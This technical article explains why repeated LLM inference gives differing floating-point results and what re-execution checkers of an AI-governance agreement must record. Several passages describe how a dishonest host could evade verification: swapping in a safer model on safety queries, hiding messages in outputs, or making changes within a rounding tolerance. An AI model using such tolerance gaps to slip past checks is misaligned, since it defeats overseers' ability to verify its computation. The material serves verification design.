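# Re-running AI model inference for verification when floating-point results differ

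## What it means to re-run a model's computation

Re-execution checks a claim about what a computer did by having a second party run the same program on the same input and compare the results. For an AI model, the claim is usually that a particular model produced a particular reply to a particular text. Researchers who study how states or companies could police an agreement on AI have taken up the method because it requires no trust in the party making the claim. With most software, a difference between the two runs means that something went wrong. But a large language model run twice on the same input can give slightly different numbers, and occasionally different words, even when both parties are honest.

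Suppose two rival states have signed an agreement that limits what certain data centres may do. Neither wants the other's inspectors to read its files, so both agree to accept the judgement of a language model, the AI verifier. A company runs the AI verifier on one facility's records, using NVIDIA H100 chips, and reports the verdict "compliant" to both states. Neither state observed the run, and each now wants to re-run the computation. One state has H100s, but the other has only A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. Both chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many calculations at once. The company is the host, the party that runs the model and reports its output. Each state is a checker, a party that re-runs the computation to test the report. The research literature mostly calls these roles "prover" and "verifier", but "verifier" is easy to confuse with the AI verifier, which is a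 model.

Checkers re-run the computation because the verdict alone doesn't show how the host produced it. The host might have run a smaller or doctored model under the agreed model's name, dropped an awkward page from the records, or slipped an extra instruction into the prompt. It might also have done everything properly and then reported a different word. Customers of commercial AI services have the same problem. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for repeatable inference, notes that today's cloud services give them no cryptographic or economic assurance that the claimed model ran on the claimed input. A re-run with the agreed model exposes a swapped model or an edited verdict. It exposes a doctored prompt only if the checker has the original records, or something that fixed their contents beforehand. A match shows where the word "compliant" came from, but it doesn't show whether the facility complied.

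Letting a model make such a judgement is still a proposal, though a serious one. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that a capable model could stand in for a trusted third party when two sides must compare secrets and no cryptographic protocol is practical. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also calls for several parties to be able to verify the model's computation, by running it inside a protected area of the chip.

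### Re-execution in proposals for AI agreements

The fullest treatment is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. It defines a declaration as faithful if running the declared computation gives the claimed result, and as unique if nobody could feasibly have produced the declaration without doing the declared work. To test faithfulness for inference (the use of a trained model), the checker re-runs a random sample of the prompts. Uniqueness needs further constraints, such as requiring the numbers inside the model to match as well as the final text. Even if a declaration is faithful, the host can cheat through the program itself. In the paper's example, a host submits code that swaps in a safer model whenever a query touches on safety. Re-running that code would reproduce the swap, so somebody has to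 examine the code as well.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts more emphasis on the records. In its scheme, the host's data centre sends out cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix a piece of data without revealing it. The host later discloses the data inside a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. Software there confirms that the data match the commitments and tests them against the rules, and only the results leave the neutral data centre. The tests may be very elaborate. The report mentions using a specialised AI system that reads text, which is similar to the AI verifier in the example. It discusses repeating the original computation mostly in a footnote, which says that replication without noise is possible but perhaps difficult.

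In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also want a data centre that all parties trust for re-running computations. They are mainly concerned with training. The checker repeats short segments of a declared training run to see whether they lead from one saved state of the model to the next. They rate the feasibility as medium and estimate one to five years of development. They also raise the possibility of a mutually trusted AI system that evaluates other models.

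*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) places replay third in an assumed four-stage pipeline. The paper's own device handles the second stage, taking hashes of all traffic in and out of a data centre (a hash is a short string computed from data, which changes completely if one bit of the data changes). In the third stage, a separate cluster replays the recorded inputs and confirms that the outputs match precisely. The fourth stage judges whether the computation was legal. An AI verifier works at this fourth stage, and its verdict is also the output of a computation, so the verdict needs to be checked by replay too. The paper leaves the replay method to others, and requiring a precise match is a problem when floating-point results differ between runs.

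### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The facility's records and the question for the AI verifier become one long list of tokens, which the model processes in a single parallel pass called prefill. Each layer of the model multiplies lists of numbers by large tables of weights, which are values fixed by training, and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. The software stores some results for every token in the KV cache so that it does not have to compute them again.

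At the end of the pass the model gives a score, or logit, to every token in the vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and T is a setting called temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. The software then draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. By convention, temperature 0 means no draw at all: the software takes the token with the highest logit.

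The chosen token is added to the list, and the model runs again to score the next one. This phase, called decode, generates one token at a time because each token is part of the input for the next. The KV cache removes the need to reprocess earlier tokens. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites usage figures from the model marketplace OpenRouter, where a typical request has about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 reply tokens. Such a request takes one prefill pass and about 600 decode steps.

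Scher and Thiergart note that decode speed depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory than on how fast it can calculate, so decode uses the chip's computing capacity poorly. Servers therefore process many requests together in a batch, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. The host's machine may have been processing forty other requests while evaluating the facility, and the batch size can affect the numerical results.

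Sampling is an obvious reason for two runs to differ, and an easy one to remove. The "random" draw comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that repeats its sequence exactly when it starts from the same number, the seed. Baker and colleagues put intentional randomness first in their list of six obstacles to exact replication, and their remedy is to record and share the seed. Removing this randomness doesn't guarantee identical outputs, because the logits can vary before the draw. Thinking Machines' blog post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services give varying answers even at temperature 0, where nothing is left to chance in the draw, and so do open-source programs on a user's own hardware.

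### Floating-point numbers and rounding

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that holds its digits. FP32 uses 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. BF16, a format common in AI, also has one sign bit and eight exponent bits, but only seven fraction bits. The two formats therefore cover about the same range, but BF16 is much less precise. It has eight significant binary digits and FP32 has 24, including a leading 1 that neither format needs to store.

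A result with more significant binary digits than the format can hold has to be rounded, so the order of additions can change the final sum. Suppose a computer adds 256 + 1 + 1 and rounds every step to BF16. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers, since it holds eight significant binary digits and 257 needs nine. If the computer adds from the left, 256 + 1 is 257, halfway between 256 and 258. The standard rule rounds a tie to the neighbour whose last stored binary digit is zero, which here is 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256. If the computer adds from the right, 1 + 1 is 2, which BF16 holds exactly, and 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. The same thing happens in FP32 with larger numbers. Adding 1 twice to 16,777,216, which is 2 to the power 24, leaves it unchanged, while adding 2 gives 16,777,218.

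Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so the way the terms are grouped can change the total. Thinking Machines added eight numbers, four positive ones and their negatives, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. The true sum is zero and all the totals were tiny, but a checker comparing bits would count 102 different answers.

Unlike in the BF16 example, a GPU typically keeps the running total of a matrix multiplication in FP32 and rounds to BF16 only when it stores the result, as Cankaya describes. This makes disagreements rarer but larger, because the gap between adjacent BF16 values is 65,536 times the gap in FP32. If two orders of addition give FP32 totals of 256.99997 and 257.00003, the first rounds to 256 in BF16 and the second to 258, so the next layer receives inputs that differ by nearly one per cent. A matrix multiplication can involve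 thousands of additions for every number it outputs, and even a small model such as Qwen3-4B has 36 blocks of these operations, so a few totals will eventually round differently.

Most of these differences don't change the text, but they can when the top two tokens are nearly tied. For example, BF16 values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. Suppose the host's run gave "compliant" a logit of 20.125 and "violation" 20.0. If the re-run lowers the first and raises the second by one step each, their order reverses, and the verdict changes at temperature 0. An AI verifier that writes out two thousand tokens of reasoning before its verdict has about two thousand times as many chances for this to happen as one that gives a one-word answer. After one token changes, the rest of the text may be completely different, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it.

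*Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which develops a method for proving that a model ran as claimed, measures how often honest repeats diverge. In each of ten sessions, the same model ran three times on the same GPU with the same input, and the second and third outputs were compared with the first. Sixteen of the twenty comparisons matched token for token, and the other four differed even though nobody was cheating. The sample is small, and the rate will depend on the software.

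Computers add integers exactly, so the simplest remedy for rounding that Baker and colleagues suggest is to convert the model's weights to integers and do the arithmetic on those. The software must still handle overflow carefully. In their example, an eight-bit integer stops at its maximum of 127, so (127 + 50) − 50 gives 77, while 127 + (50 − 50) gives 127.

### Equal bits or near matches

The two checkers in the example have to decide what counts as a match. They could require bit-exact results, meaning identical in every bit, which is a clear rule that leaves a cheating host no room to argue. But the state with the A100s would probably find a mismatch even if the host had followed every instruction, and a false accusation between rivals could wreck the agreement that the check was meant to protect.

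Verifiers could instead set a tolerance, an amount of numerical difference that they accept as honest. The host could then make any change that keeps the results within the tolerance and attribute the difference to rounding. According to Cankaya, such changes might include altered software, unreported extra work run in the same batch, and messages hidden in the outputs.

How much this matters depends on who the host is. Cryptographers traditionally assumed either a semi-honest party, which follows the protocol but snoops, or a malicious one, which may break it in any way. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) described a third kind, the covert adversary, which cheats only when it is unlikely to be caught. The paper had in mind business, politics and diplomacy, where being caught damages a reputation. Cankaya adopts the same model for agreements between rival states,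 and it suits the host in the example.

The definition includes a deterrence factor, ε. A protocol has deterrence ε if it detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. The probability applies to each attempt because a host that cheats only one time in a hundred can't be caught more than one time in a hundred, however good the check. Cheating remains possible, but the protocol can make it unprofitable on average. If the host gains G from an undetected cheat and loses L if caught, it does better by behaving honestly whenever εL exceeds (1 − ε)G. This requires L to exceed G when ε = 1/2, but only G/9 when ε = 9/10.

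Aumann and Lindell add a second condition, that the protocol may declare a party a cheat only if it did cheat. Rounding differences make it hard to meet both conditions. A checker who requires identical bits will accuse honest hosts whose results differ only by rounding. Widening the tolerance avoids those accusations but lowers ε, the guaranteed probability of detection, for any cheating small enough to fit within it.

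Checkers may be able to avoid the choice by eliminating the differences. Baker and colleagues think fairly straightforward methods can replicate inference exactly, and they are much more confident about this than Harack and colleagues are in their footnote. Newer experiments tend to support Baker and colleagues. Cankaya ran unmodified inference software repeatedly and got identical bits for most of the models tested, provided that the type of GPU, the software versions, the batch size and a few other conditions stayed fixed. This is encouraging for the state that has H100s, but less clearly so for the state that doesn't. It also doesn't explain the four stray runs in *Seal, Then Sample*. *Seal, Then Sample* attributes them to the order of floating-point operations on the GPU, but does not identify which kernel (the small program that carries out a single operation on the chip) was responsible.

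## Why the same request gives different numbers

A model's weights and its input determine which numbers a GPU multiplies and adds, but not the order of the additions. The order depends on the software, the chip, the number of GPUs sharing the work and the number of other requests on the machine. In a few kernels it also depends on timing that nobody controls. A checker can copy the host's software, chip and batch size but not its timing, so it matters which of these caused a difference in the results.

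### Concurrency and batch size

The usual explanation is concurrency. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, they finish in an unpredictable order, and the additions supposedly follow that order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation. Thinking Machines quotes a passage from it as an example of the belief, then tests that belief.

The first test multiplied two 2,048 by 2,048 BF16 matrices, then repeated the multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU. Every result was bitwise identical to the first. The GPU was adding rounded numbers in parallel, so if thread timing determined the order of the additions, at least some of the four million outputs should have changed.

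The second test changed only the batch size. Thinking Machines multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, then multiplied a batch of 2,048 rows, starting with that same row, by the same matrix. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect the first row's result, yet the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The difference is larger than usual because the test adds products of up to about a million that mostly cancel. Running the same script again on the same GPU and software gives the same difference.

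In these tests, the matrix multiplication has run-to-run determinism, meaning that the same program on the same machine with the same full input always gives the same bits. But it lacks batch invariance, so a request's result can depend on how many other requests the machine processes with it.

A server's full input is every request in the batch, so the company running it could truthfully call it deterministic in that sense. But a customer sees only one request, and the batch size changes from moment to moment with the load from other customers. Thinking Machines concludes that this changing batch size is the main reason nearly all commercial services give inconsistent answers at temperature 0, and adds that servers built on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

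Experiments on whole models support the distinction. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text twice alone and then in a batch. In every valid experiment, the two solo runs chose the same token at every step, but the batched runs often chose a different token at some step.

### Atomic additions

Concurrency causes differences in kernels that use atomic additions. Suppose 100 cores must each add a number to the same total. Atomic addition guarantees that every number is counted, but the numbers are added in the order they arrive. According to Cankaya, that order depends on factors such as which threads are waiting for memory, what the cache holds and whether the chip has slowed down from heat. Because the order affects rounding, two runs of such a kernel can give different bits even on the same machine with the same batch.

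Inference software rarely needs atomic additions. A batch usually contains enough rows for each core to work on its own sum. When it doesn't, the cores can save partial totals, and a later step can add them in a fixed order. Thinking Machines says a typical forward pass (one pass of tokens through the model) contains no atomic additions.

Cankaya found exceptions in some models with compressed weights, which the GPU converts from integers back to floating-point numbers during inference. One compressed version of Qwen3-8B gave repeatable results with a conversion kernel called Marlin. With Marlin switched off, the inference software used another kernel, ExLlama, and repeated runs diverged. ExLlama's source code contains atomic additions. A kernel like that could explain the four stray runs in *Seal, Then Sample*, but so could a batch that changed size between runs.

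Version 3.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA Core Compute Libraries has three settings that let programmers choose how reproducible a sum should be. The loosest allows atomic additions, so the total may vary from run to run. The default adds in a fixed tree, which gives the same bits every time on one GPU but may give different bits on another. The strictest gives the same total on different GPUs but takes longer.

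### How the batch changes the order of a sum

Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of K products, where K is often in the thousands. A fast kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one core, which adds up all K products for every number in the tile. In an example from Thinking Machines, an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes 64 tiles of 128 by 128. An H100 has 132 such cores, so more than half of them would be idle.

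To use the idle cores, a kernel can split each sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and add the partial totals at the end, which is called split-K. With one more 1, the earlier BF16 example becomes 256 + 1 + 1 + 1, whose exact sum is 259. A single core adding from the left still gets 256. If two cores take two numbers each, the first gets 256 and the second gets 2, which makes 258. The same thing happens with FP32 totals, but the discrepancy is much smaller.

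Most AI software leaves the choice of kernel to a library such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that cuBLAS chooses among many kernels based on the chip and the shape of the matrices. In decode, each request contributes one row, so the shape changes whenever the batch size does. A few extra requests can therefore lead cuBLAS to pick a kernel with a different tile size or split.

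For small batches, the kernel may also give a different instruction to the tensor cores, the units that multiply small blocks of a matrix. An instruction designed for 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32. A smaller instruction is faster, but it may add the products in a different order. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

Some software picks its kernels by autotuning, which means timing several candidates on the local chip and keeping the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and it selected the same configuration on all three chips for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on one chip, the selected configuration changed for one of the nine shapes, because two candidates were almost equally fast. Software that retunes itself when it starts could therefore produce different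 bits after a restart.

Attention, the operation through which a token uses information from earlier tokens, has the same problem along another dimension. It sums over all the earlier tokens, and when the text is long and there are few requests, the kernel divides that sum among cores. It might split a thousand cached tokens into four pieces of 250 in one run and a different number of pieces in the next. Some kernels also process cached tokens separately from new ones, which can change the grouping for the same text. With blocks of 32 tokens, a 128-token text takes four blocks if all its tokens are new, but five if 80 are cached and 48 are new, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones.

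*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program, with the model Llama-3.1-8B. On default settings, running a prompt alone and running it in a batch gave bit-for-bit identical logits in 177 of 296 comparisons. The logits matched less often when the server divided up the prompt differently or reused cached results.

Changing the batch size doesn't always change the result. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the gap between the top two logits in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 altered that gap at about 54 per cent of steps, but a batch of 32 never did. With texts of 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes altered it, so someone who tested only at that length would conclude that the software was batch-invariant. They treat these exceptions as accidents of one library, one chip and one model. *Inference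 for Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that a single prompt to Qwen3-8B gave the same text alone, in a batch of 32 and in two batches of 128, but that the text changed at token 58 in a batch of 8.

The content of the other requests in a batch seems to be irrelevant. In Cankaya's experiments, only the shape of the batch affected a request's numbers.

### Chips and approximate functions

Two chips that run the same kernel in the same order can still round differently. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), which summarises earlier measurements, reports that three generations of NVIDIA tensor core accumulate products with different numbers of bits: 24 on the V100, 25 on the A100 and 26 on the H100. In the example, one state owns A100s and the other owns H100s.

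Different chips often run different kernels. NVIDIA warns in its documentation that the same function with the same inputs may not give bit-identical results on another GPU architecture. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications in cuBLAS using FP32. Results differed between the A100 and H100 on four of them, and between the A100 and L40S on all seven. In each of these cases, at least 88 per cent of the output numbers differed, but by no more than about five millionths of the size of the outputs. Where two chips gave the same results, Cooper and colleagues concluded that cuBLAS had happened to choose the same kernel on both.

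Approximate functions can cause differences even when numbers are added in the same order. Attention uses exponentials, and the step that rescales activations between layers uses square roots. GPUs compute these quickly in special circuits that use lookup tables. The international floating-point standard, IEEE 754, prescribes the correctly rounded answer for basic arithmetic but leaves designers free to approximate exponentials. Cankaya found that NVIDIA's results can differ from the correct answer by up to two units in the last binary digit. A given chip makes the same error every time, so this matters only when the host and the checker use different hardware. Software computes the sines and cosines that many models use to encode a token's position, and the results can depend on the version of the mathematics library.

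### Library versions and multiple GPUs

Updating the software can change the kernels. According to the cuBLAS documentation quoted in a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, routines from one cuBLAS version give the same bits on every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores, but NVIDIA doesn't guarantee this across versions.

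Cankaya compared versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, using the model Qwen2.5-7B on A100s. The activations differed by 1 to 5 per cent, far more than a last-digit error, because the discrepancy grew through the layers. Updating from 12.8 to 12.9 on the same type of chip changed nothing, so a checker can't tell from version numbers alone whether an update will change the results.

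A large model may not fit on one GPU, so the host may use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices across several. Some layers split cleanly, with each GPU computing its own share of the outputs from start to finish. In others, each GPU holds part of every sum. If C GPUs share the input X and the weights W in this way, the layer's output is

XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

where each GPU computes one term and the GPUs then add the terms together. The effect is the same as split-K, except that the pieces are on different GPUs and the number of GPUs decides how many pieces there are. Every block of a typical model contains two such layers, one at the end of attention and one at the end of the network that follows it.

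Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran Qwen3-8B on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs at three batch sizes with a fixed random seed. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the twelve combinations produced twelve different texts for every problem. Batch-invariant kernels only reduced the average to about eight distinct texts per problem, because they don't correct for the number of GPUs. Changing only the number of GPUs changed the model's accuracy by more than four per cent. Placing whole layers on different GPUs has no effect, because the GPUs then pass results along without adding them together.

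Cankaya roughly ranks these causes by the size of their effect. Number format matters most, followed by the choice of attention software and the type of chip, with batch size and tensor parallelism lower. On that ranking, the state with A100s should expect larger discrepancies than the state with H100s, even if the state with H100s gets the batch size wrong.

### Expert routing

Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a small router scores every expert and picks the few with the highest scores. One version of Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer and uses the top eight. If rounding swaps the experts ranked eighth and ninth, the token passes through different weights, and a tiny discrepancy becomes a large one before the model outputs any word.

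Near-ties between experts are common. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured the gap between the last expert chosen and the first one rejected in two such models. Between 62 and 79 per cent of the gaps were smaller than 0.1, and some may have been exact ties in BF16. The study was about compressed models, so it doesn't show how often an honest re-run would change experts. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) found that rounding flipped near-tied experts when only the arrangement of the GPUs had changed, but this was during training.

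Mixture-of-experts routing amplifies any differences that the other causes produce. Without those differences, it picks the same experts each time. Several mixture-of-experts models gave bit-identical results in Cankaya's repeated runs.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

At temperature 0, rounding can change which token is chosen only when the top two logits are close, as in the earlier flip from "compliant" to "violation". Let g be the gap between those two logits, and suppose rounding can move any logit by at most ε. In the worst case, the highest logit falls by ε and the second-highest rises by ε, so their order can reverse only if g is at most 2ε.

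Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a batch of 32 with solo runs over 32,640 steps in FP16, a 16-bit format. Batching changed 62 tokens, all among the 1,405 steps where the gap between the top two tokens was below 0.05. In a separate comparison of formats, the same model had 320 token changes in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The smallest shift they saw in the gap was eight times larger in BF16 than in FP16, which is the factor expected because BF16 has three fewer fraction bits.

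Larger models behave in much the same way. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested five models with between one and 14 billion weights. Batching changed 0.3 to 1.3 per cent of tokens, counting only up to the first change in each text. In four of the models, the replacement was always one of the top three candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model trained to write out long chains of thought, about a tenth of the replacements came from outside the top fifty, which near ties don't explain.

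Researchers disagree about whether errors build up as the text gets longer. Yuan and colleagues write that small errors accumulate during generation, and *LLM-42* (2026) also describes drift that spreads from one decoding step to the next. Chu and colleagues compared the KV cache of a batched run with that of a reference run. The difference stayed small and steady until the first changed token, when it jumped, by a factor of 41 for one half of the cache in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their evidence is more direct, and it suggests that long texts diverge because they contain more near ties, not because errors build up.

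Even a low rate of changed tokens can make a long reply likely to differ. Batching changed 0.48 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens on one set of mathematics problems. If every token carried that risk independently, a 600-token reply would be unchanged only about 6 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the risk is concentrated at points where the top candidate tokens are nearly tied.

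In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City", which is also correct. When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were the same, which is strong evidence that batch size had caused the variation.

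Yuan and colleagues measured how much such changes affect a model's performance. They ran four models at temperature 0 in twelve configurations, varying the GPU type (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). They report variation of up to 9 per cent in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in answer length. Their detailed results show that these are standard deviations, so the extremes were further apart. If twelve scores have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must differ by at least 17. The results for AIME 2024 were as follows.

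| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Answer length, BF16 (tokens) | Answer length, FP32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

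The first two are reasoning models, and their answers could run to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the others. With only 30 problems, one changed answer moves the score by more than three points, so accuracy is a noisier measure than the share of answers whose text diverged. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90 per cent of the first model's answers differed at some point in the text between configurations in BF16, but only 2.2 per cent did in FP32.

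One of the paper's examples shows how small a difference can change the most likely token. In one configuration, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65 per cent to 46.64. The first pair of probabilities implies a logit gap of 0.125, the same single BF16 step that separated "compliant" from "violation" in the earlier example. This doesn't depend on the paper's view that thread timing causes the differences, since the configurations differed in batch size, chip and number of GPUs, all of which change the arithmetic in a repeatable way.

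### A borderline verdict

Companies already use language models as judges, mostly to compare other models' answers, and these judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same case. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) sent each case ten times to commercial models at temperature 0, with the model version held constant. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) had a verdict flip rate of 4.9 per cent on one benchmark, and about 40 per cent among the cases where its verdict ever changed. Across models, the overall rate ranged from 0.13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to between 5 and 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found rates of 2.8 and 7.9 per cent for two small OpenAI models at temperature 0. Neither study had access to the companies' servers, so rounding is a likely but unproven cause.

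The AI verifier's verdict could change in the same way. Suppose the facility's records show a week of heavy computing that its operators describe as weather simulation. On the host's H100s, in a batch with forty other requests, the AI verifier writes that the power readings are "consistent" with this, and after two pages of reasoning it concludes "compliant". The state with H100s re-runs the request in a batch of one, so cuBLAS chooses a different kernel, and "unusual" becomes slightly more likely than "consistent". The rest of the reasoning follows from that word and ends in "violation". The state with A100s gets a third text, which happens to end in "compliant".

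All three parties ran the right model on the right records. The state that got "violation" may well suspect fraud, because its verdict contradicts the host's report. It would learn more from the first token where the two texts differ, and from how close the top two logits were there, than from the verdicts. Neither verdict is wrong unless the agreement specifies which chip, software and batch size count as the reference.

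## What to record so that a run can be repeated

The state with H100s had to guess the host's software and batch size. With a proper record, it could have repeated the run exactly, and a conflicting verdict would then have been real evidence. According to Cankaya, the arithmetic depends on only five things: the GPU model, the exact weights, the parallelism layout, the software versions and the batch size at each forward pass. If these stay the same, ordinary inference programs without atomic additions should produce the same bits every time, with no special settings.

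A checker also needs the input and the settings that turned logits into tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking inference despite rounding noise, adds the temperature, any rule that excludes unlikely tokens, and the seed. The seed is useful only if the checker also knows the sampling algorithm, because two programs can draw different tokens from the same seed. To compare vLLM with Hugging Face's Transformers library, Karvonen and colleagues had to write code that copied vLLM's sampling procedure. *Inference for Reasoning Models* has a longer list, which includes the cache state and the template that the software wraps around a user's message. The table combines the three lists.

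| Item | What the host records | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Exact GPU model and number of GPUs | Rarely |
| Weights | Hash of the weight files in the number format that the host runs | With each new model |
| Parallelism | How many GPUs share each layer, separately for prefill and decode | Rarely |
| Software | Versions of the inference program, PyTorch, CUDA and the driver; attention kernel; custom or autotuned kernels | With each update |
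| Batch | Number of requests in each pass; if a pass mixes prefill and decode, the phase and length of each request | Every pass |
| Cache | Which prompt tokens reused results from an earlier request | Every request |
| Input | Full list of token numbers, after the template | Every request |
| Sampling | Algorithm, temperature, exclusion rules and seed | Every request |
| Output | Reported tokens and a hash of one late activation | Every request |

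Items that rarely change can go into one configuration file, which each request's record can refer to by its hash. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends writing this file before the run starts, because a file written afterwards may omit the setting that mattered. The paper also rejects version names such as "main", because the files they refer to can change.

Papers often omit even basic details. The book cites a 2026 survey of 9,018 papers for which researchers ran language models on their own machines. Among those that released no code, only about 36 per cent named the inference software.

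### Cankaya's experiments

The main evidence that the five numerical items are enough comes from experiments Cankaya published in June 2026. Cankaya rented GPUs from two cloud companies and ran unmodified copies of vLLM and Transformers, usually on texts of about 10,000 tokens. Cankaya then measured the distance between two runs' results, which is zero only if every number matches. The comparison included hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next) for Transformers but not for vLLM, whose public interface gives access only to the final log-probabilities.

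One test ran the same 1,134-token prompt through Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven GPU products. Within each product, the distance between runs was exactly zero. Separate cards of the same product also agreed, including A100s that came from two companies and had different connectors. They could have differed, because manufacturers switch off faulty cores and the faults vary from chip to chip, but every card of a given product has the same number of working cores.

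The H100 and the newer H200 also matched each other exactly. The A40 and the A100 didn't, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. Their results differed almost as much as those of the A100 and the H100. The host should therefore record the exact product, not just the generation.

The re-run has to use the same tensor parallelism as the original run, but spreading whole layers of Mistral Small 3 over one, two or four A100s made no difference in Cankaya's tests. The software has to match too. Cankaya traces the divergence between results from CUDA 11.8 and 12.1 to kernels that NVIDIA added and removed in cuBLAS 12.0.

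Batch size had a less regular effect. In decode, neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes produced identical results for a request. Cankaya calls these groups of batch sizes equivalence classes. They were the same for every prompt of a given length, but became rarer as the text grew longer. In prefill they became more common with length, and above about 4,000 tokens the batch size stopped mattering. A long prompt already fills the matrices with rows, so extra requests no longer change the choice of kernel. In a typical request with a 5,400-token prompt and 600 decode steps, the batch size may therefore have no effect during prefill but still affect many of the decode steps.

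The host doesn't have to share the forty other requests that were batched with the AI verifier's request, because their wording made no difference to the result. The checker can replace them with dummy text.

However, the dummy text probably needs to be the right length. Cankaya asks for lengths only when a pass mixes prefill and decode. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), who describe a scheme for repeatable inference in *BlockLock*, kept one request and the batch size constant while varying the contents and lengths of the other requests. With ordinary padding, which lengthens every text to match the longest, the constant request's output agreed in only 52.59 per cent of comparisons. When they also fixed the padded width, agreement rose to 100 per cent, even though the other requests still varied. Software that doesn't pad may be less sensitive to length, but lengths take up so little space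 that the host might as well record them for every pass.

Some mixture-of-experts models may be an exception to the rule about words. Karvonen and colleagues point out that some designs limit how many tokens each expert can accept, so a neighbour's tokens can affect which experts a request gets. Cankaya's repeated runs of mixture-of-experts models don't test this if each repeat had the same neighbours.

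Cankaya also chose the batch sizes in advance. That is easier than replaying the log of a busy server, where the batch may change at every step.

### Attention kernels and cached prompts

The attention kernel is easy to leave out of a record, but it has a large effect on the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that switching vLLM from FlashAttention to FlashInfer changed the text for 39 to 55 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. When the kernel stayed the same, 0.86 per cent of repeats differed. The book doesn't explain these remaining differences, but batches that formed differently are a plausible cause.

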